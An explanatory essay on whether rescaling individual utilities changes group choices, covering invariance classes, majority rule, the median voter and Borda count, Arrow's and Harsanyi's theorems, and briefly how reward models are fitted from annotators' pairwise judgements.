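# Does rescaling individual utilities change the group's choice? Majority rule, mean-voter results and reward learning

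## Utility scales and what it means to rescale them

Social choice theory is the study of ways to combine several people's preferences into one ranking or choice for the group. An electorate can do this by counting votes and choosing the option that more people prefer. A government comparing two health policies may instead want to estimate how much each person gains or loses and add up the numbers. Counting requires only each person's ranking, but adding requires numbers in a common unit, and it is far from obvious that different people's satisfaction can be measured in the same unit. If the unit is arbitrary, an analyst could double one person's numbers and still describe that person correctly, but the doubling might change the group's choice. Much of the disagreement between people who count and people who add is about what such a doubling means.

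### Utility functions and their transformations

A utility function assigns higher numbers to the options a person prefers. In *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2001) define a function u as representing a person's ranking if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the person ranks x at least as high as y. The numbers could measure something other than pleasure, such as life expectancy or the range of opportunities open to someone, which is why d'Aspremont and Gevers prefer the neutral name "evaluation function".

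Infinitely many utility functions can represent the same ranking, because applying any increasing function to the utilities preserves their order. For example, researchers often code survey answers about self-reported health, "excellent, very good, good, fair, poor", as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Morreau and Weymark (2016) point out in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* that the codes 10, 4, 3, 2, 1 are just as valid if the answers carry only an order. The second coding widens the gap between "excellent" and "very good" from 1 to 6 but keeps the ranking the same.

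Affine transformations are a narrower class. They multiply every utility by a positive number and then add a constant, V = aU + b, as in the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. If one gap between utilities is twice as large as another, it remains twice as large. Multiplicative transformations, V = aU, are narrower still. They add no constant, so they also preserve the zero point and the ratios of the utilities themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* compares these to switching between centimetres and inches.

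Rescaling, in the broad sense, means replacing a person's utility numbers with an increasing function of them. Below, it means multiplying them by a positive constant unless stated otherwise.

### Three voters

How much a rescaling matters depends on whose utilities are rescaled. Suppose three voters choose between options A and B, and their utilities for A minus their utilities for B are +1, +1 and −1.5. The majority outcome, which is the option more people prefer, is A, because two of the three voters prefer it. The utilitarian sum is the total of everybody's utilities for an option, and dividing it by the number of people gives mean utility. A also has the higher utilitarian sum, by 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5.

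Doubling the third voter's numbers changes the differences to +1, +1 and −3. They now total −1, so B wins on total utility, while A still wins the majority vote, two to one. The totals tie when the third voter's numbers grow by a third, and B wins with any larger increase.

Other transformations of the same numbers have different effects. The last row below assumes that the first two voters have utilities of 1 for A and 0 for B, and that the third voter has 0 for A and 1.5 for B.

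| Change to the numbers | Differences, A minus B | Total | Sum chooses | Majority chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1, +1, −1.5 | +0.5 | A | A |
| Double the third voter's | +1, +1, −3 | −1 | B | A |
| Double everybody's | +2, +2, −3 | +1 | A | A |
| Add 10 to both of the third voter's | +1, +1, −1.5 | +0.5 | A | A |
| Cube everybody's | +1, +1, −3.375 | −1.375 | B | A |

An outcome is invariant under a class of rescalings if no rescaling in the class changes it, and scale-dependent if at least one does. Both terms therefore apply only relative to a stated class. The option with the highest sum is invariant when everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same positive factor, or when a different constant is added to each person's utilities. It is scale-dependent when people's utilities are multiplied by different positive factors, or when the same nonlinear increasing function is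 applied to everyone's utilities, as in the cubing. The majority outcome is invariant in every row, because an increasing function never reverses a person's preference.

### What the numbers tell us about people

Theorists decide which invariances a rule should have based on what information the utility numbers are supposed to carry. A profile U = (U₁, …, Uₙ) lists the utility functions of all n people. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, sort profiles into sets whose members carry the same information. Information invariance requires a rule F to give the same ranking for every profile in a set, so F(U) = F(V) whenever U and V carry the same information. A comparison is meaningful if it is true in every profile of the set or false in every one. If only each person's own ranking carries information, "Person 1 is better off with x than with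 y" is meaningful, but "Person 1 is better off than person 2 with x" is not, because adding a constant to all of person 2's utilities can reverse it without changing either person's ranking.

The table lists the main informational assumptions, ordered by how much comparison between people they allow. In the transformations column, every φ is increasing and every a is positive. A subscript i marks anything that may differ from person to person.

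| Assumption | Transformations that lose no information | What can be compared between people | Is the utilitarian sum invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | Vᵢ = φᵢ(Uᵢ) | Nothing | No |
| Cardinal, no comparison | Vᵢ = aᵢUᵢ + bᵢ | Nothing | No |
| Ordinal, levels comparable | Vᵢ = φ(Uᵢ) | Who is better off | No |
| Unit comparability | Vᵢ = aUᵢ + bᵢ | Gains and losses | Yes |
| Full comparability | Vᵢ = aUᵢ + b | Levels, gains and losses | Yes |
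| Ratio scale | Vᵢ = aUᵢ | All of these, and ratios of levels | Yes |

"Cardinal" here means that one person's utility differences can be compared with each other, so she can say that moving from z to y matters twice as much to her as moving from y to x. That alone doesn't make it meaningful to add her utilities to other people's, because her unit may have no relation to theirs. Unit comparability is the assumption that utility gains and losses, though not levels, can be compared between people. It is the weakest of these assumptions under which adding makes sense, and the classic axioms for the utilitarian sum include it. Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to the case at the top of the table, where nothing is comparable between people.

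When more transformations are allowed, the rule can use less of the information in the utilities, because its choice must stay the same under every one of them. d'Aspremont and Gevers illustrate the difference with a count. With n people, s options and no two utilities equal, rankings alone distinguish (s!)ⁿ situations, while one common ordinal scale distinguishes (ns)!. For the three voters and their two options, majority rule works with the 8 situations that rankings distinguish, while a common ordinal scale distinguishes 720.

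Some combinations of stretches and shifts cannot be used as an assumption about which utilities carry the same information. One example combines individual stretches with a common shift, Vᵢ = b + aᵢUᵢ. Reversing this gives Uᵢ = Vᵢ/aᵢ − b/aᵢ, where the shift differs from person to person. The reverse is therefore not a rescaling of the same form, so "carries the same information" would hold in only one direction. d’Aspremont and Gevers credit this observation to the economist Avinash Dixit.

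Which row is right depends on what utility is, so mathematics alone can't settle it. If utility is a feeling that each person knows only from the inside, comparisons between people are hard to justify, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. Comparisons are easier to justify if utility is an objective condition, such as the resources someone has.

### Relabelling and changes of intensity

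The third voter's difference could have gone from −1.5 to −3 in two ways. She may have rated the options out of 10, and a clerk then converted her ratings to a scale out of 20. This is a relabelling, a rescaling that changes the numbers but not the person's feelings or behaviour. Or she may have learned that she would lose her job if A were chosen, and now cares twice as much. This is a change of intensity, a real change in how much a person cares, which may alter behaviour as well as numbers.

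The numbers are the same whether the doubling came from the clerk or the job. If it came from the clerk, the sum switches from A to B only because of a bookkeeping accident, and it is good that majority rule ignores the doubling. If it came from the job, the switch to B is what adding utilities is meant to produce, and the majority outcome leaves out something important.

Amartya Sen, who developed the standard framework for adding interpersonal comparisons to Arrow's theory, noticed the problem in 1977. If a rule must give the same result when everyone's numbers double, because the unit of measurement may have halved, it must also give the same result when everyone's actual welfare doubles. Morreau and Weymark illustrate this with two people. Option x gives them 40 and 70, and option y gives them 50 each. Suppose the group should choose the option with the higher total unless somebody falls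 below a fixed level of hardship, in which case the worst-off person takes priority. Nobody is in hardship at first, so x wins by 110 to 100. Then everyone's actual welfare halves, to 20 and 35 under x and 25 each under y. People are now in hardship, so y wins. If the unit of measurement then halves too, the figures return to 40 and 70 under x and 50 each under y. Actual welfare has not changed in this last step, so y should still win, but a rule that uses only the figures must choose x again.

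Their remedy is to supply the scale along with the numbers, specifying the possible values, their order, and what each value means. This suits grades, because a rubric can specify what earns an A. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, doubts that anything fixes the meaning of well-being numbers in this way, and proposes removing the numbers. Like your mass, how good an option is for you is not itself a number. Utilities assign numbers to degrees of well-being, just as kilograms and grams assign different numbers to the same mass. Nebel therefore defines rules directly on degrees of well-being, so any doubling is a real doubling of well-being rather than a change of labels.

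The usual defence of invariance is that without it a rule would depend on arbitrary labels. Nebel answers with rules that violate invariance but contain no arbitrary labels. One of them fixes some positive amount of well-being, λ, and scores a person at level v as −exp(−v/λ), which gives extra weight to the worse off. The ratio v/λ is the same whatever the unit, so relabelling can't affect the ranking, but changing people's actual well-being can. If everyone is at λ, the average score is about −0.368. If half the people are at λ/2 and the other half at 2λ, it is about −0.371, so the equal distribution ranks slightly higher. Halving everyone's well-being changes these averages to about −0.607 and −0.573, so the unequal distribution then ranks higher.

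A defender of invariance can instead appeal to a more general principle, which Nebel calls automorphism invariance. It says that if a change preserves every relation among the degrees of well-being, the group's ranking should stay the same. The best reason for it is that nobody could detect such a change. If everyone's well-being doubled overnight, every comparison between people and between options would stay the same. Nebel replies that the right ranking may not be fully knowable, that our judgements about which outcomes are better could themselves be evidence about well-being, and that differences may exist even if nobody can detect them. He grants that a theory with no special amount like λ is simpler, other things being equal.

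I think the replies show that invariance is a substantive ethical claim rather than a rule of grammar. But they matter less for the third voter than they may seem to. It would be hard to detect if everybody's well-being doubled, but if gains can be compared between people, a doubling of hers alone would show up against the other two. Under unit comparability, doubling only her numbers counts as a change of intensity, while doubling everybody's may be just a change of unit. Under either assumption without comparison, doubling only hers also counts as a relabelling.

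Someone can support a rule that ignores intensity without believing that intensity cannot be compared, a caution Nebel takes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. For example, they may accept that the third voter has more at stake than the other two combined and still hold that each person should get one vote.

### Noisy choices

A single choice cannot separate a relabelling from a change of intensity, since the third voter picks B before and after. Repeated choices carry more information. People asked to make the same comparison many times are not perfectly consistent, and they tend to waver more when the options are close. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is a standard way to describe this. In it, the chance of preferring one option is the logistic function of the utility difference:

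P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)) / s))

Here s is the noise scale, the amount of randomness in a person's choices, measured in the same units as that person's utility. Many presentations set s to 1 and omit it. If two options have equal utility, the person picks each with probability one half, whatever s is. If their utilities differ, the person picks the one with higher utility almost every time as s shrinks towards zero.

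If the third voter's noise scale is 1, her utility difference of −1.5 means she picks B about 82% of the time. If her utilities double and her noise scale stays the same, that rises to about 95%, which an observer could see. It would also rise to 95% if her utilities stayed the same and her noise scale halved, perhaps because she had started to read the options more carefully. If the clerk converts her scale, her utilities and noise scale both double, so the ratio in the formula stays the same and she still picks B 82% of the time. An observer can therefore use her choice frequencies to infer the utility difference divided by the noise scale, but not either one separately.

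Developers of AI systems meet the same ambiguity when they train on human judgements. People called annotators compare or rate outputs, for instance by picking the better of two answers from a chatbot. From many such comparisons, the developers fit a reward model, a function that scores outputs, and then use it to train an AI system to produce high-scoring outputs more often. They usually look for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model, with s equal to 1 for every annotator.

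## The view that only rankings should count

Choice frequencies alone don't show whether one person's unit of utility is larger than another's. Ordinalists respond by giving up on a common unit and using only people's rankings.

### Why leave out intensity

Observers can learn how people rank options by watching what they choose. If someone takes tea whenever tea and coffee are both on offer, that is good evidence that she prefers tea, but not that she wants it more than her neighbour wants coffee. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that introspection doesn't help either, because nobody can use it to measure what is going on in another person's mind. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) quotes an older version of the argument from William Stanley Jevons, who suggested that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another. If every feeling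 were magnified in the same ratio, the more sensitive person would still make the same choices, and nobody could discover the difference.

Jevons was in effect multiplying one person's utilities by 1,000. This doesn't change the result of a majority vote. But if utilities were summed, that person's preferences would decide almost every question, because of a number that nobody can check.

List agrees that behaviour alone can't fix the comparison. Even a full record of people's heartbeats and brain activity would settle it only if we also assumed that the same reading meant the same amount of pleasure in everybody. But he denies that this makes comparison impossible, and borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A linguist hears speakers say "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The evidence fits both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part", but people translate anyway, relying on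 long-standing conventions to choose between them. In the same way, people could compare utilities by adopting a fixed link between outward signs and feelings, or by judging that certain conditions matter equally for everyone. An ordinalist can reply that the stakes are much higher here, because the convention would decide whose interests prevail, and the people who lose by it have a reason to reject it.

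Ordinalists also worry about exaggeration. Suppose each of the three voters reports their utility for A minus their utility for B, and the group adds up the reports. The true differences are +1, +1 and −1.5, so A wins by 0.5 if everyone is honest. The third voter can make B win by reporting −3. The other two can respond by reporting +5 each, and so on until everyone reaches the end of the permitted scale. If the scale stops at 10, the reports become +10, +10 and −10, and adding them gives the same winner as a majority vote. In a majority vote between two options, the third voter can't exaggerate. She can only vote for A or B, and voting for A would help the option she likes less.

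### Why majority outcomes survive rescaling

*Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium* (Duggan, 2004) defines a majority as preferring A to B when more voters have u(A) > u(B) than have u(B) > u(A). Applying an increasing function φᵢ to each voter's utilities doesn't change these counts, even if the function differs from voter to voter.

1. φᵢ(uᵢ(A)) > φᵢ(uᵢ(B)) exactly when uᵢ(A) > uᵢ(B), so every voter stays on the same side.
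2. The number of voters on each side therefore stays the same, and so does the majority outcome.

For example, dividing the first voter's utilities by 100, keeping the second's unchanged and multiplying the third's by 1,000 makes the differences +0.01, +1 and −1,500. B now has the higher total by almost 1,500, but A still wins the vote by two to one. The proof assumes that people always vote for the option they prefer, so it doesn't cover noisy votes, where rescaling someone's utilities can change how often she votes for each option.

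The same reasoning covers every rule that takes only rankings as its input. Applying an increasing function to each person's utilities leaves the rankings unchanged, so the rule gives the same result. Conversely, when the number of options is finite, a rule that is invariant under all such functions, chosen separately for each person, uses only the rankings. If two lists of utilities give the same ranking, some increasing function turns one list into the other, so the rule must treat them alike.

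### The median voter

Majority rule works especially well when the options lie along a line, as tax rates do. Suppose three people have to agree on a number, and their ideal points, the numbers they each like most, are 0, 1 and 5. Suppose also that their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person likes an option less the further it lies from her ideal point in either direction.

The median ideal point, 1, is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other option in pairwise majority votes. It gets the votes of the people at 0 and 1 against anything higher, and those of the people at 1 and 5 against anything lower. The same argument works for any odd number of voters, because the median voter and everybody on one side of her form a majority. This is the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black proved for committees. Harold Hotelling and Anthony Downs applied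 the idea to elections. Duggan explains that if two candidates care only about winning, and voters back the platform they prefer, both candidates end up proposing the median voter's ideal point.

The utility numbers don't affect this result. The median is 1 whether the person at 5 loses one unit of utility for each step away from 5, loses a million, or has losses that grow with the square of the distance. Even if her ideal point moved from 5 to 500, which is a real change in what she wants rather than a rescaling, the median would stay at 1, while the average ideal point would rise from 2 to 167.

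### The Borda count

Majority rule compares two options at a time, while the Borda count uses whole rankings. An option's Borda count is the average share of voters who prefer it to each other option. With three options, each voter can give 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. Each option's Borda count is then its total divided by the highest possible total.

The count uses only rankings, so rescaling utilities cannot affect it, but adding an option can. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. With only these options, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Then somebody proposes C, and the rankings are as follows.

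| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A now gets 6 points out of 10, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. No voter has changed how they rank A against B, and all five rank C below B.

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the economist Kenneth Arrow objected to rules under which the choice between two candidates can depend on whether a third is running. He imagined an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have handed in their rankings. He thought the group should cross out the dead candidate's name and choose among the rest using the voters' rankings of them. In his example, two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. With 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for the four places, x wins with 10 points to z's 8. If y drops out, x and z tie, even though every voter ranked y below x.

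Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, offers a more favourable interpretation of the Borda count. Suppose someone wants to maximise total utility but knows only the rankings. She has no reason to think that the utility gap between one person's first and second choices is larger than the gap between another's second and third, so her best guess is that all the gaps are equal. Adding up the utilities estimated this way gives the Borda count. In the example with five voters, the two who prefer B put C between B and A. The count uses C's position as a rough measure of intensity, so it treats their preference for B over A as twice as strong as the other voters' preference for A over B.

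It also lets voters exaggerate again. If the three supporters of A pretend to prefer C to B, the points become 6 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, and A wins again. So the argument from exaggeration supports a majority vote between two options more than it supports rankings in general. Lehtinen, in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, doubts that tactical voting is a fault at all. He thinks comparing voters' utilities is legitimate, and argues that tactical voting is beneficial by this measure.

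### Majorities that go round in circles

With three or more options, there may be no Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters rank A, B and C like this:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each option loses to another by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Whoever sets the order of voting decides the result. If the group votes on A and B first and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B and C, A wins, and if it starts with C and A, B wins. Arrow thought something like this had happened in Congress, where the three options were no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

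Rescaling utilities can't break the cycle, because it doesn't change majority outcomes. Utility totals can't form a cycle, because if A's total is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's is higher than C's.

Single-peaked preferences rule out cycles when the number of voters is odd, but they are much less helpful when a decision involves several issues. Duggan reports a result that Charles Plott proved in 1967. Except at the edge of the available policies, an option can beat all the others only if it is some voter's ideal point and the remaining voters can be paired so that the two in each pair want to move away from it in opposite directions. Three people whose ideal points form a triangle can't meet this condition. Even when a group meets it, a tiny change in one voter's preferences can mean that it no longer holds.

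According to *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1998), no alternative to majority rule is better at avoiding inconsistent results. The paper considers very large electorates and sets exact ties aside. It compares rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, decide between two options using only people's preferences between those two, and rank x above y whenever everyone prefers x. Whenever people's rankings are limited enough for some such rule to be consistent, majority rule is consistent too. For any other such rule, there are limits on rankings under which majority rule is consistent and the other rule isn't.

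### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any rule could turn people's rankings into a consistent group ranking. The group ranking has to compare every pair of options, and it has to be transitive: whenever x ranks no lower than y, and y no lower than z, x must also rank no lower than z. Roberts gives the conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
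- Independence: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x and y.
- Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group always follows, whatever everyone else wants.

With at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, no rule satisfies all four conditions. Arrow's original version had two other conditions in place of Pareto, and he derived Pareto from those two and independence.

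His proof for two people is simpler if we assume that neither is ever indifferent between two options. Suppose they disagree about x and y, and the rule sides with the first person, who prefers x. Now let the first person's ranking be x, y, z and the second's y, z, x. The group prefers x to y by assumption, and y to z because both people do. By transitivity it must then prefer x to z, although the second person disagrees. By independence, the group's choice between x and z can't depend on where either person ranks y, so the rule sides with the first person whenever she prefers x to z and the second person doesn't. Repeating this step with other rankings shows that the rule sides with her on every pair, which makes her a dictator.

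The only way to avoid a dictator is to call every disagreement a tie, and that fails as well. Suppose the first person ranks the options x, y, z from best to worst, and the second ranks them z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, so the group does too. They disagree about y and z, so those tie, and by transitivity the group must prefer x to z. But the two people also disagree about x and z, so x and z should tie too.

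Majority rule escapes dictatorship but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. The Borda count always produces a ranking, but breaks independence.

### Why cardinal utilities don't help

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that using cardinal utilities, which carry more information than rankings, doesn't avoid the theorem if the utilities can't be compared between people. The four conditions still lead to a contradiction as long as each person's utilities can undergo their own affine transformation.

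Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give a quick proof. Suppose somebody's utilities are p for x and q for y, and we want to replace them with any other two numbers, p′ and q′, that come in the same order. Multiply by a = (p′ − q′)/(p − q) and add b = p′ − ap. The multiplier is positive because the order is the same, so this is a permitted rescaling, and we can choose a different one for each person. (If p and q are equal, adding a constant is enough.)

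Rescaling can therefore turn the three voters' differences of +1, +1 and −1.5 into +100, +0.01 and −3, or into +0.01, +0.01 and −150. Without comparisons between people, all three sets describe the same preferences, although A has the higher total in the first two and B in the third. Only the signs stay the same. Under independence, the rule can use only information about A and B, so it can use only these signs, which give each voter's ranking of the two options.

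Cardinal utilities carry more information than rankings only when there are at least three options. A voter might say that moving from A to B matters three times as much to her as moving from C to A. But a rule that used this ratio to decide between A and B would depend on her feelings about C, which independence rules out.

List points out that a zero point with the same meaning for everyone, such as the point where a life contains as much pleasure as pain, is enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion, even without information about intensity. For example, a group could rank options by how many people they leave above zero, and settle ties by following one fixed person's preferences. This rule satisfies all four conditions without comparing the size of anybody's gains.

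Blackorby and Bossert conclude that a reasonable rule needs some comparison between people. Arrow instead continued to hold that such comparisons have no meaning, and gave up the requirement that the rule work for every combination of rankings. He thought people might share enough values that the troublesome combinations wouldn't arise. The theorem doesn't determine which condition to abandon, so someone who already distrusts comparisons can accept it and remain an ordinalist.

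### The indifferent majority and the desperate minority

The best-known objection to ordinalism applies even when there are only two options, so that no cycle is possible. *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) describes two couples deciding what to do after dinner. Three of the four people have only mild preferences, but the fourth, Mr Smith, is too tired to keep his mind on a game of bridge. Suppose the other three slightly prefer bridge to listening to music, so that they gain 1 each from playing and he loses 20. Bridge wins by three votes to one and leaves the group worse off by 17. The vote would be the same if his loss were a thousand times larger. If people on both sides cared equally on average, the majority's choice would also have the higher total, so the objection matters only when intensities differ. They often do in politics, where a minority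 may stand to lose its livelihood over something the majority barely cares about.

An ordinalist can accept that Mr Smith has more at stake. His friends can see that he is tired and have little reason to suspect an act. In a large electorate, voters don't know most of the others, and far more people would claim to be desperate if such claims carried extra weight. Strong feelings also don't always deserve extra weight. Arrow compares a man's dislike of factory smoke ruining his grounds with his "extreme distaste" for heathenism in Central Africa. The two preferences have the same form, and deciding which should count is a value judgement. A rule that gave extra weight to intense preferences would give the man more say about heathenism the more fanatical he became.

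These replies are strongest against fine comparisons between people, but some rough comparisons are hard to doubt. In Sen's example, which Roberts repeats, the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. Majority rule gets this case right, because the other Romans outnumber Nero. But anyone who accepts the comparison accepts that gains and losses can sometimes be weighed across people, and needs a further reason not to weigh them when the people with most to lose are outnumbered.

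Voting isn't the only protection a minority has. A constitution can exempt certain questions from majority vote, so that no vote can deprive people of their homes or their religion. But its drafters have to judge that losing a home is worse for one person than a slightly longer drive to work is for another, and they can't learn that from rankings alone.

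## The view that utilities should be added on a common scale

Utilitarians think a group should make such judgements openly and in every decision. They would weigh the lost home against the longer drives and choose the option with the highest total utility. To do this, they need a way to measure how much each person gains or loses, and a reason for adding up the results. The economist John Harsanyi looked for both in how people evaluate gambles.

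### Measuring utility with gambles

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use fruit to explain how gambles can measure utility. Suppose somebody likes bananas most, strawberries second and coconuts least. If a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut has a utility of 0, her utility for a strawberry is the probability s at which she is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. If s is 0.5, strawberries are halfway between the other two. If she would swap her strawberry for a 10% chance of a banana and a 90% chance of a coconut, she likes strawberries only slightly more than coconuts.

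John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that these numbers also predict how she ranks every other gamble, provided her preferences meet a few consistency conditions. She prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

If she had used grapes and lemons as the ends of the scale, every number would have changed by the same affine transformation. Gambles therefore give each person cardinal utilities, but they don't show how one person's unit compares with another's.

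### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published his theorem in 1955. It has three premises:

- For each person, how good gambles are for that person fits expected utility theory.
- How good gambles are overall fits expected utility theory too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the Pareto condition applied to gambles.)

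It follows that one gamble is better overall than another exactly when it has a higher weighted sum of people's expected utilities, w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ, for some fixed positive weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive this for two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas most and coconuts least. Suppose an apple has utility 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry 0.8 for Bob. On the scale for overall goodness, giving both of them bananas scores 1 and giving both of them coconuts scores 0. How good is it to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry?

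1. Consider a coin toss. On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry. On tails, both get coconuts.
2. Compare it with a toss on which only one of them can win. On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. On tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.
3. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both cases, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The two tosses are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto condition they are equally good overall.
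4. Let w be the score for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and v the score for the reverse. An apple is worth a 60% chance of a banana to Ann, so giving her an apple and Bob a coconut scores 0.6w. Giving Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry scores 0.8v.
5. The two tosses have the same expected score, so giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry must score 0.6w + 0.8v.

An egalitarian can object to step 3. Ann and Bob end up with similar fortunes when they win or lose together, but in the other toss one of them always gets a coconut while the other gets something better. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for gambles. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that, before the coin lands, neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to prefer one toss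 to the other.

The premises of Harsanyi's theorem don't determine the weights in the sum. Doubling all of Ann's utilities and halving her weight leaves the group's ranking unchanged. Changing the weights can offset any such rescaling, but the theorem leaves open how much a banana for Ann matters compared with one for Bob. Greaves accepts that the theorem supports a weighted sum at most.

To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add an impartiality principle, under which an outcome becomes neither better nor worse if people swap their levels of well-being. Everyone's utility must then depend on well-being in the same way, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the comparison. But this principle only makes sense if we can already compare Ann's level of well-being with Bob's. Harsanyi thought that people who accept his premises have to act as if they could compare utilities, even when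 they lack the evidence to do so objectively.

His second argument, from 1953, is about someone who chooses for a group without knowing which member they will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. Their expected utility is the average of all the members' utilities. The equal chances give each member's utility equal weight, but the chooser still has to compare being Ann with an apple to being Bob with a strawberry. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people in a similar position would protect themselves against the worst outcome instead of maximising the average.

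### Do gambles measure welfare?

Amartya Sen argued that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorems needn't measure welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) describe him as finding the theorems hardly relevant to social ethics. Suppose well-being has its own scale, and a person's utility from gambles is the square root of her well-being. She is then indifferent between 25 units of well-being for certain and a coin toss between 100 and 0, because √25 is 5, and so is the average of √100 and √0. If Ann and Bob are both like this and their utilities have equal weights, Harsanyi's formula ranks 25 units for each as equally good as 100 for one and none for the other, even though total well-being is 50 in the first case and 100 in the second. The formula gives extra weight to the well-being of the worse off, a view that philosophers call prioritarianism.

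Sen's objection concerns applying the same nonlinear rescaling to everyone's utilities. Taking square roots preserves each person's ranking of outcomes that involve no risk, but it can change which outcome has the highest total, as cubing did for the three voters. Harsanyi therefore needs a reason to add the utilities derived from gambles rather than a nonlinear rescaling of them. The economist John Weymark developed the objection formally, but in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) he concedes that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory.

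Harsanyi replied that it would be odd to use people's utilities from gambles to choose social policies and yet refuse to call them measures of welfare, which he called a "camouflage operation". This doesn't really answer Sen, who was asking why those numbers should be used at all. Greaves offers a better reply by comparing well-being to the size of boxes in a warehouse. It may be obvious which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice the size" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume, and none of these is correct until somebody chooses one. Greaves thinks that talk of amounts of well-being was similarly vague before decision theory, and that Harsanyi was proposing a way to make it precise, not confusing utility with a quantity people already understood.

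There are other ways to measure well-being, but each relies on an assumption. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in one state of health are as good as one year in a better state, which assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its years. They also ask how many people's small improvements are as good as one person's large improvement. This method assumes that well-being adds up across people, so it can't be used to argue for adding. Measuring well-being with gambles assumes that people should be neutral about risks to their well-being. On that assumption, a fair double-or-quits bet on all of someone's well-being would be exactly as good for her as turning it down, which is hard to believe if well-being already has a scale of its own.

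Greaves's reply rebuts the charge that Harsanyi made a mistake, but it doesn't oblige anyone to adopt his scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, on any scale, if the premises and the impartiality principle are true, the right attitude to inequality between people must match the right attitude to risk within one life. So someone who thinks a guaranteed well-being of 25 is as good for Ann as a coin toss between 100 and 0 can't also think that a group should care only about total well-being.

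### Axioms for the utilitarian sum

Harsanyi's theorem takes one set of people with one set of preferences. It doesn't require the weights to stay the same if those preferences change, which is why it can coexist with Arrow's theorem, although Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proves a version that covers many sets of preferences at once. Another argument for adding utilities uses no gambles. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, imagine a planner who knows everybody's utilities and wants a rule that works for every possible profile. With at least three options, the utilitarian sum is the only rule that satisfies these four axioms:

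- Independence: the ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities for x and y.
- Strong Pareto: if nobody is worse off with x than with y, x is at least as good, and if someone is also better off, x is better.
- Anonymity: the ranking stays the same if people exchange utility functions.
- Invariance under unit comparability: the ranking stays the same when Vᵢ = aUᵢ + bᵢ replaces Uᵢ, with one positive a for everybody.

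The proof shows that options with equal totals must tie. For example, if x gives three people utilities of 6, 1 and 2, and y gives them 3 each, both options total 9, so they must tie.

1. Sort the numbers for each option, to get 1, 2, 6 for x and 3, 3, 3 for y. The axioms make it irrelevant who has which number.
2. In each position, subtract the smaller number from both. This leaves 0, 0, 3 for x and 2, 1, 0 for y. By the invariance axiom, subtracting a different constant from each person's utilities makes no difference.
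3. Sort and subtract again. The result is 0, 0, 1 for x and 0, 1, 0 for y.
4. Sort once more. Both lists are now 0, 0, 1, so x and y tie.

If x had a higher total than y, the planner could imagine lowering one person's utility under x until the totals were equal. The lowered version would tie with y. By strong Pareto, the original x would be better than the lowered version, and therefore better than y.

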